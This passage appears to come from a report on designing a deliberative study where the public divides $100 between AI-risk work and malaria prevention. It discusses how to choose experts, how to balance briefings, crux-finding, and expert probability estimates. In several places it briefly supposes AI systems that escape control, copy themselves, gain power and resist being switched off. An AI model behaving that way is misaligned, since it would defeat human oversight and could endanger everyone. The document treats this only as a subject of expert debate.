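The figures don't establish that the company got a friendlier public by paying for a briefing. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on the proposals but not on the general question about AI's impact, so it is unclear how much of the rise the forum caused. The share of participants who had ever used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, and some may have warmed to AI because they tried it.

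The comparison on the proposals is more informative. It covers 36 items in four countries, or 144 results, of which 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore seems to have changed some views, though the participants and controls were not perfectly matched. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed the study, and in Germany the groups already differed on 13 items before the forum.

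Some of the changes were inconvenient for a company that makes chatbots. In Brazil, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by about 1.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale among participants and barely changed among controls. Support also fell relative to controls among Spanish and American participants. A briefing written purely to please Meta would probably not have had that effect.

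The committee's anonymity is still a problem because an outsider can't check whether it included anyone who thinks chatbots do more harm than good. Meta says that working with outside experts and civil society groups helps it "mitigate against any biases", and Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta published the results because it values openness. Publishing the committee members' names would have taken little effort and would have let other people judge the claim about bias.

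Meta and Stanford held another forum in 2024. In November 2025, the Stanford lab ran a larger collaboration on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. It involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur among the bodies that vetted the briefing. Anyone can look up what these organisations have published and who funds them, which they could not do for the 2023 committee.

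Some of the vetters also served as expert panellists. That makes recruitment easier, but a vetter who overlooks an argument when checking the briefing is unlikely to raise it on the panel. Having six companies instead of one may dilute the interests of each, but all six stand to gain commercially if people accept AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks and more open to it if the agent had to ask for final approval.

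Both forums were about product design. A company would have more at stake if the question were whether to build the most advanced systems at all.

### The opposing sides nominate

Here the organiser lists the sides and asks an organisation from each to name its own speakers. When this works well, each side is represented by someone who believes its argument and knows the strongest form of it, and no side can complain afterwards that the organiser chose a weak speaker to represent it.

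The method works only if each side has someone to nominate its speakers. In 2014 the Oregon review considered a county ban on some genetically engineered crops. The official campaign for the ban provided its own advocates, but the organisers had to find the opponents themselves. The aid study would have a worse version of this problem. Several organisations exist to warn about AI catastrophe, and a malaria charity could quickly name a speaker, but the skeptical account covers several different views, and no single body can nominate speakers for all of them.

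One side can also disrupt the event by withdrawing. Just before an Australian citizens' jury on container deposits in 2000, the speakers from the beverage and packaging industry pulled out. To keep the balance, the organisers told the speakers in favour of deposits to stay away too, and assembled a library of written information instead. As a result, the jurors could not question anyone.

Roberts and colleagues interviewed witnesses after the wind farm juries, and all of them disliked the format of one side against the other, mostly because the issue had more than two sides. One also thought it unfair to pit voluntary groups against an industry that could afford "slick presentations". Nomination may also reward the most forceful advocates. Koehler's findings with film reviews suggest that people who hear only the extremes underestimate how much the rest agree.

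An organiser can guard against a walkout by recording each side's evidence in advance and naming reserve speakers. The organiser could also discourage extreme nominations by asking each side which opponents it finds most reasonable and inviting at least one of them.

### The participants choose

South Australia went furthest with this method in 2016, when it held two juries on nuclear power and waste. The first had 50 members and heard from 23 witnesses, whom the jurors chose from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second had 350 members and heard from 31 witnesses. Its list had 200 names, of which a group of stakeholders suggested 160 and the jurors added 40.

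Letting participants choose the experts gives the organiser the least room to rig the evidence, and participants can fill gaps that an expert would miss. But Carson and Schecter describe the session in which more than 300 people ranked their preferred experts as "somewhat-chaotic". They add that jurors may ask for celebrities, who are rarely available, or for experts who will confirm what they already think. Jurors don't know early on what they need to learn, but if they wait to choose, the expert may be busy.

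The first of these timing problems would be severe in the aid study. Few participants could name an AI researcher, and those who could would probably name the head of a company. Letting participants choose the experts may deserve its top ranking for a local wind farm, but on AI risk they would mostly choose people who are famous.

The remedy is to let people choose whom to hear from after they have learned the basics. In Victoria, for example, juries on a 30-year infrastructure plan spent the first day hearing from witnesses chosen by an oversight panel, then picked the later witnesses themselves. Eight hundred people can't easily do this, but a pilot group of 30 could read a draft briefing, question a few experts and say who else they wanted to hear from. The foundation would then recruit the people they named for the main study.

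### A random draw

A lottery needs a written rule for who belongs in the pool, such as everyone who has published at least two papers on a listed topic in the past five years. Someone outside the study draws names from the pool and invites people in the order drawn, so nobody can pick a friend or leave out an enemy. Lotteries are much less familiar than the other methods, so the case for and against them has to rest mainly on argument.

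The first weakness is that panels are small. If 30% of the pool holds the risk-concerned account, a random panel of five will include no one who holds it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The organiser can prevent this by dividing the pool into groups and drawing a fixed number from each, though someone must then define the groups.

Refusals are the second weakness. Suppose the pool is split evenly between risk-concerned experts and skeptics, and 40% of the risk-concerned experts accept an invitation but only 20% of the skeptics do. On average, two-thirds of the panel would then be risk-concerned. This could easily happen, because a person who finds the subject too speculative may not want to spend a Saturday on it. The overall acceptance rate would be 30%, close to the 28% that the wind farm organisers got. Replacing each person who refuses with someone from the same group would help, as would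 paying witnesses for their time, which none of the ten projects in the 2020 study did.

A lottery may also pick experts who explain things poorly. The organiser could have everyone drawn rehearse in front of a few ordinary people, and use the rehearsals to coach them without dropping anyone.

### Why the pool matters as much as the draw

Even when experts are drawn fairly, the briefing depends on who is on the list. The five pools below all consist of real experts, but each would give the aid study's participants a quite different briefing.

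| Pool | What its members know best | What a panel of only these people would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current AI systems work and how quickly they improve | Training in predicting social effects or comparing ways to spend aid |
| Forecasters | How to turn incomplete evidence into a probability | A track record on events that have never happened |
| AI safety researchers | How a system might escape control, and what research could do about it | People who looked at the danger and decided it wasn't worth a career |
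| Social scientists | How institutions and workers respond to new technology | Detailed knowledge of how advanced systems behave |
| Development economists | What $100 achieves against malaria or poverty | Knowledge of AI |

People choose these fields partly because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a stronger reason to become a safety researcher than someone who thinks the idea is silly. A high level of concern among safety researchers is therefore only partly evidence about the danger, because it also reflects who takes the job. Development economists made a similar choice in the other direction when they decided to spend their careers on present poverty.

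Combining the pools doesn't solve this if one is much larger. If a combined list of 1,000 names had 800 machine-learning researchers and 50 development economists, a random draw of five would include no development economist about 77% of the time. Participants might then divide the $100 without hearing from anyone who had studied the alternative.

It makes more sense to start with the questions participants have to answer. To divide the money, they need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, whether $100 would make it less likely, and what $100 would do for malaria. No single field covers all of these, so each question should have its own pool of experts and its own seats on the panel. How many seats each question gets depends on a judgment about what matters. The foundation should publish the numbers with its reasons, because a critic can object to "four seats on AI and one on malaria"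 more easily than to a list of unfamiliar names.

### Interests on every side

People who know a subject well usually have something to gain or lose from what others think of it. The clearest case is the staff of AI companies, who can see things about the newest systems that outsiders can't and may also own shares in the company. The bias could go either way, because a company might play down the danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product sound powerful.

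A safety researcher whose salary comes from a funder worried about extinction has an interest in that worry continuing. In the aid study this interest is unusually direct, because the researcher's own organisation might receive the money that participants give to AI risk. A malaria charity has the same interest in the other half of the $100. A critic who has spent years calling the danger exaggerated may have no money at stake, but would find it embarrassing to change position in public. The foundation also has an interest if it already funds one of the two causes.

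Some of these ties are hard to see. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* looked at academics whom a US congressman had invited to a roundtable. One consulted for Meta. Another announced a move to Google DeepMind, an AI company, within days of the event. A disclosure form that asked only about past income would have missed that move.

People also notice others' interests more readily than their own. All seven wind farm witnesses worried about bias in the others, and several gave no sign of recognising that they might be biased too. One called the renewable energy lobbyists an "industry mouthpiece". The lobbyists felt accountable to their investors for what they said, while some witnesses who worked outside universities saw academics as "loose cannons" who answered to nobody.

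People who stand to gain from the result can give evidence, because participants can question them, but they should not vet the briefing, where participants could not see their influence. Excluding them entirely would leave a panel of people who know little about the subject. Everyone in either role should fill in the same form, covering employers, grants, shares, job offers under discussion, and any public position on the issue. Like other kinds of disclosure, the forms would probably help the committee and later readers more than the participants.

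### A combined procedure for the aid study

No single route looks good enough for the aid study, but they fail in different ways, so the foundation could combine them:

1. The foundation publishes the questions that the briefing must answer and the number of experts for each.
2. Organisations with opposing views each name a member of the advisory committee. They include at least one that thinks the AI question is a distraction.
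3. The committee defines a pool for each question, and an outsider draws the names.
4. A pilot group of 30 people from the country tries the briefing and says what is missing. The committee then adds experts or material.
5. Before the main study begins, the foundation publishes the names, the interest forms and the refusals.

This would take months. If people accepted at the same rate as they did for the wind farm juries, finding ten witnesses would take about 36 invitations. An energy project in the Canadian province of New Brunswick approached 34 people to find seven, and at that rate finding ten would take almost 50 invitations.

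The foundation would still choose which organisations name the committee. If it could afford to, it could set up two committees through different organisations and have each prepare a briefing without seeing the other's. A split-briefing test would show how much the choice of committee affected the answers.

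## Balancing risk-concerned and skeptical accounts

Once the aid study's committee has recruited its experts, someone has to condense their views into a few paragraphs that participants can read in ten minutes. People reject the risk-concerned account for different reasons. If the briefing gave each account a single paragraph, the skeptical one would leave out most of those reasons.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, which would be too capable for people to control, or whether it is possible. By contrast, the eleven skeptics whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited in 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* thought, as a group, that AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They doubted that it would wipe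 out humanity by then, but one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Participants whose briefing quoted only Newport might conclude that dangerous AI will never exist, while some who saw only the 2023 skeptics quoted might give AI risk a large share of the $100.

### Five positions

A fair briefing needs to cover at least five positions. They answer different questions, so one person can hold several of them.

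Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, recently made a strong case for fearing an AI catastrophe in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Christiano argues that within a year companies could build AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people could well lose control of it along the way. Slowing down at that stage would be hard. Companies protect their systems so poorly that a rival could steal them, and nobody has mature methods for detecting problems. Christiano therefore sees a severe risk even in the next 6 to 12 months.

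Other experts expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that AI's effect on the economy is slowed because firms first have to build products around a new ability, change how they work and deal with regulation. In a recent note, Narayanan applies this to AI research too. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to define as a task, and thinks this helps them stay in control.

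Proponents of this argument acknowledge its limits. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Narayanan also says that people could lose control if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop.

A third group puts present harms first. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that terms like "super intelligence" distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect their concern. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. On this view, talk of extinction helps the companies whose conduct ought to worry people now. Such critics don't necessarily side with Narayanan and Kapoor. For example, Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk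 on AI in education, also rejects the word "normal".

Some people accept that the danger is real but doubt that money can reduce it. Much of their case can come from people who fear catastrophe. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. One worried participant in the 2023 study wrote that many very competent people had worked on the technical problems and made very limited progress. And if the outcome depends mainly on whether a few companies slow down, a $100 donation to research may not affect it. The reply is that limited progress could also be a reason to spend more, and that Christiano still runs a research organisation.

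The last position concerns the harm done by delaying AI's benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on what AI companies can release burden the people who build a tool instead of those who misuse it, and deny the public its benefits. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and governments could at least control enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the best systems within months. A broader version of the argument is that people may die during a pause who would have been saved by a medicine found with AI. The number of such deaths is as hard to estimate as the chance of extinction. In the aid study, the argument is relevant to funding for campaigns to slow AI down, but not to funding for safety research.

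Even the first position combines several claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed, and a person can accept the direction without the speed. None of the three is a claim that anyone will die. The briefer should therefore organise the text by question (how soon, how dangerous, whether money helps, what the downsides of delay would be) and, under each question, include only the positions that address it.

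### Three ways to draft the text

The foundation could hire one neutral author. This is the cheapest method, and it would give the text a consistent style and level of difficulty. But the author may not know the best version of every argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and an author committed to neither may still find one more natural. People from each camp need to read the draft before anyone relies on it.

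Alternatively, each side could write its own case and the other side could check it for accuracy. Participants would then read arguments written by people who believe them. The check is useful because opponents often summarise each other's views in words the other side would not choose. For example, AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes to them the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The check would show whether they accept that wording.

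The checkers need a narrow job, or they will veto whatever persuades people. They could mark a sentence as false, misleading or merely disagreeable. The writer would have to change only the false and misleading sentences, and a referee would settle disputes. The method also gets laborious as positions are added, since five camps each checking the other four makes 20 checks. Even after checking, the camp with the best writer may still persuade the most people.

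The third method builds the briefing around cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. Participants read what the experts disagree about, what each answer would imply and what evidence exists so far. This focuses them on the points that matter, but somebody has to find the cruxes first.

### How 22 forecasters looked for cruxes

The most thorough attempt is an adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the worried group.

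Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes, most of them questions that events would settle by 2030. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and developed four for closer study.

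To measure a crux, they asked each participant how likely a "yes" was, and what the participant would then think was the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They calculated what the participant should think after a "no", because the two possible later estimates must average out to the current one:

current estimate = (chance of yes × estimate after yes) + (chance of no × estimate after no)

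Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a crux question resolves "yes" at 20%. If a "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, a "no" must raise it to 29.7%. The best cruxes are those expected to change the estimate most when each answer's effect is weighted by its probability, so an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a weak crux.

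The formula also limits the chance a skeptic can assign to a large rise in their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Many popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes.

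After eight weeks, the groups' median estimates had barely changed, at 20% and 0.12%. Six of the worried participants had lowered theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of its opponents' arguments closely matched the opponents' own list. The researchers judged the match themselves, though, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either, since the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The skeptics also had a reading list on AI risk and three sessions with experts on the subject, so most of the extra material favoured concern.

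A better explanation is that the two groups were waiting for different evidence and trusted different kinds of argument. The worried group's top cruxes were mostly about research on making AI do what people want, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, but the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics.

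The study had few participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how experts in general would respond. But it isn't unusual for opponents to still disagree after an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in these projects, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

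These forecasters couldn't resolve their disagreement in eight weeks, so the aid study's participants can't resolve it in an afternoon. The participants may also change their views much more than the forecasters did, because most have no settled position to defend. A list of cruxes would at least let them see which assumption their answer depends on.

### What the rival forecasters have added since

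In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor published their "normal technology" essay. At a workshop that July, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. This fits the 2023 result, where questions about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

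The two camps then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted it from conversations with both sides, who rewrote it until it represented their views. They agreed on 11 points, including that nobody has solved the problem of training AI to follow human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. This kind of joint drafting seems to be the best way to produce the shared facts in a briefing.

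However, shared facts go out of date. In the same essay, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The writers may not have had mathematics in mind, but a participant who read their sentence in December 2026 would get the wrong idea of what AI can do.

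Progress in mathematics also changed at least one well-informed person's mind. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030. Events seem to have influenced him more than an opponent's arguments, as with some of the worried forecasters in 2023.

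By late 2026 there was a short-term crux that might be more useful than those of 2023. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly, without more computers or new data, that years of progress take months. Kokotajlo thinks there will more likely than not be an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI that is better than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They also disagree about whether AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them well. Erdil is much less skeptical than the 2023 skeptics were, so this crux may not divide everyone. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the joint essay that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

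Putting this crux at the centre of the briefing would also frame the issue. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that it is the right question for a discussion of AI safety. Someone who puts present harms first, or who thinks donations won't help, could learn the answer and still divide the $100 the same way.

### What makes a message about AI persuasive

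People can find a weaker argument more compelling than a strong one because its subject is more engaging. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives some idea of the size of this problem. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Theme affected their choices more than style did. Extinction was the weakest theme overall and came last or second to last in most groups. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

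The researchers suggest three reasons why talk of extinction fails to engage people: they avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they pay less attention to things they can't connect with their own lives. The test did not compare these explanations. It measured only which messages people preferred, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some readers. The 18 messages included no argument that the dangers are exaggerated.

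The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they recommend messages about jobs and children. A neutral briefer can use the same findings as a checklist. If one half of the briefing mentions the reader's children and the other half discusses research methods, the first half has an advantage unrelated to the evidence. Content seems to matter more than wording, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment, so an omission may slant a briefing more than a few emotive words would.

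### A sample briefing

The sample begins with facts that informed people on every side should accept:

> *This briefing was checked in December 2026.* AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. This year they also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They can work alone for hours on some tasks, but they do not learn on the job as well as people do, and robots that use AI are still slow at chores such as folding laundry. AI is improving quickly, partly because AI systems help to build new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make sure a very capable system will do what people want. No AI system has killed large numbers of people.

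The date matters because an old summary would be slanted. A version from early 2025 would have left out the mathematics and made AI look weaker, which favours the skeptics. It would also have left out METR's November 2026 estimate, cited by Patel, that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR made this estimate after three months inside the company.

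The limits in the paragraph are just as necessary. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The limits also need rechecking. The journalist Thompson quotes the researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not do any job from 2022 end to end, and the foundation should check whether that is still true on the day it prints the sheet.

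Next come two deliberately flawed drafts, with the loaded words in italics. The first is risk-concerned:

> *Leading scientists warn* that companies are building machines far more capable than people. These machines could copy themselves, gain power and resist attempts to switch them off. *We would be helpless*, and *every family on earth* could die. Research on AI safety *can prevent this*.

The second is skeptical:

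> *Serious experts* call this *science fiction*. AI is *just a tool*, like electricity, and new tools take decades to spread. Predictions of doom *have always been wrong*. Meanwhile AI is hurting people today, nobody knows what $100 would achieve, and slowing AI down would *rob the poor* of its benefits.

| Words | Problem | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists warn | "Warn" implies that the danger is real, and other leading scientists disagree | Some AI experts think |
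| We would be helpless | Treats a disputed prediction as certain | People might be unable to stop them |
| Every family on earth | Makes readers think of their own family | Everyone |
| Can prevent this | Nobody has shown that it can | Might reduce the danger |
| Serious experts | Implies that the others are not serious | Other experts |
| Science fiction | Ridicules the argument without answering it | Very unlikely |
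| Just a tool | Assumes that AI will never act on its own | A technology that people can control |
| Have always been wrong | Nobody would have survived to record a correct one | Leave out |
| Rob the poor | Accuses the other side of theft | Delay benefits for poor people |

Replacing these words would not fix the omissions. The risk-concerned draft doesn't explain why a machine would resist people or show that worried experts disagree about dates and remedies. The skeptical draft leaves out that AI now helps to build AI, which could make progress much faster than it was with electricity. It also covers three other positions in its last sentence alone and doesn't mention that some skeptics consider even a small risk worth attention.

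A corrected version might read:

> Some AI experts think that AI could one day kill everyone. They expect companies to build systems that are better than people at almost everything, perhaps within a few years. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would have safe goals, and it might resist being switched off. These experts want to pay for safety research before that happens, but they disagree about how soon it could happen and which research would help. Other experts think that this is very unlikely. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to find and correct faults. They also point out that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that the argument for catastrophe has many steps that nobody has seen happen. These experts disagree about whether AI will ever be better than people at almost everything, and some still think the danger deserves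 attention. Some people would rather deal with the harm that AI does today, some think the danger is real but that $100 would not reduce it, and others worry that slowing AI down would delay useful things such as new medicines.

The first two paragraphs have 77 words each. The other three positions get one sentence each, and people who hold them could reasonably call that unfair. If readers in the pilot group want to know more about one of these positions, the committee should give it a full paragraph.

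### Malaria needs the same care

A briefer can slant the malaria half of the choice as easily as the AI half, even though malaria can look uncontroversial. The disease kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. That figure is an estimate, because many people die at home and nobody records the cause.

The evidence for prevention is unusually good. In large randomised trials in Africa, mostly in the 1990s, insecticide-treated bed nets cut deaths among young children by about a sixth. But mosquitoes in many places have since become resistant to the insecticide in older nets, and some families don't use their nets or can't replace torn ones. The effect also depends on how common malaria is locally, and extra money achieves less if another donor would have paid for the nets anyway.

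Slogans such as "$100 saves a child" are misleading. Suppose that preventing one death costs $5,000, a round figure for illustration. Then $100 prevents one-fiftieth of a death on average. If all 800 participants gave their full $100 to malaria prevention, the $80,000 would prevent about 16 deaths. A fair paragraph could say:

> In trials in Africa, treated bed nets cut deaths among young children by about a sixth. Buying and delivering a net costs about $5, so $100 pays for about 20. Most children who sleep under those nets would have lived anyway, but many thousands of nets prevent many deaths. Nets work less well where mosquitoes resist the insecticide or people do not use them.

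Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI risk. Researchers can't compare worlds with and without an extra $100 of AI safety research, and if no catastrophe happens, they can't tell whether the research prevented one. Someone might still donate to reduce AI risk because the possible loss is so large, and that reason belongs in the briefing next to the results for bed nets.

Calling one benefit "known" and the other "speculative" is misleading. Results from past trials don't guarantee the same result in this country next year, and the AI Futures writers reject the idea that people can label some risks "speculative" and then give them lower priority. A briefer can instead say that researchers have measured the average effect of nets, while estimates of how money affects AI risk rest on experts' judgement. People who read this will probably give somewhat more to malaria, but the briefing should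 still include it because the difference is real and matters to their choice.

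## Which probabilities to show, and how

The sample briefing tells the aid study's participants that some experts think AI could kill everyone and that others think this "very unlikely". Many participants will want to know how unlikely. People who work on AI often answer with their p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes this as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The committee has many such guesses to choose from, ranging from almost zero to near certainty.

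### Where the estimates come from

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% took part. In one question, the group asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

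Since 85% did not reply, worried researchers may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But that could also mean that people put down 5% when they think something is possible and have never considered it closely. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1. The group repeated the survey in 2024, but in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

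Forecasting tournaments recruit fewer people and ask more of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the world's people. The median was 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. The 2023 collaboration between worried and skeptical forecasters, which ended with the two groups at 20% and 0.12%, was a follow-up with 22 people.

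The newest expert figures come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which began in 2025 with more than 300 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey round of 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that in 2030 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" means that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives neither a single figure covering both cases nor the number of panel members who answered.

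A briefer who wants one number from LEAP therefore has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Giving the slow and rapid scenarios equal odds, and leaving out the panel's intermediate scenario, would produce roughly 6%. AI's recent results in mathematics have made the slow scenario harder to believe since June.

Even the panel's 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 for a disaster of the same size. The difference probably reflects who answered more than any fall in the danger. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out.

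For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and revised their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so it has no response rate.

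| Source | Who answered | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 89 experts, 80 superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Medians 12% and 2.13% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 worried people, 11 skeptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
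| Expert study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Harm such as over a million deaths | 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Users of the site | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related disaster kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |

Estimates from named individuals make livelier reading, and journalists like to use them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

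Such lists are a poor sample of expert opinion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 well-known people, from Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. LeCun is the only one below 10%, and the list's median is about 20%, four times the researchers' median. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to publish a number for it.

### Definition, date and policy

Two expert studies from the past 13 months give very different chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they also define catastrophe differently. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study by Saeri and colleagues, reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continue. LEAP's median expert put an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. "Catastrophic" in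 the first study could mean over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. A briefing could report either figure as "the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030" and cite real experts for it. The choice matters in practice because, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

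The definition also affects how divided the experts look. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, a sixfold difference. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, experts said 20% and superforecasters said 9%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes this comparison in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

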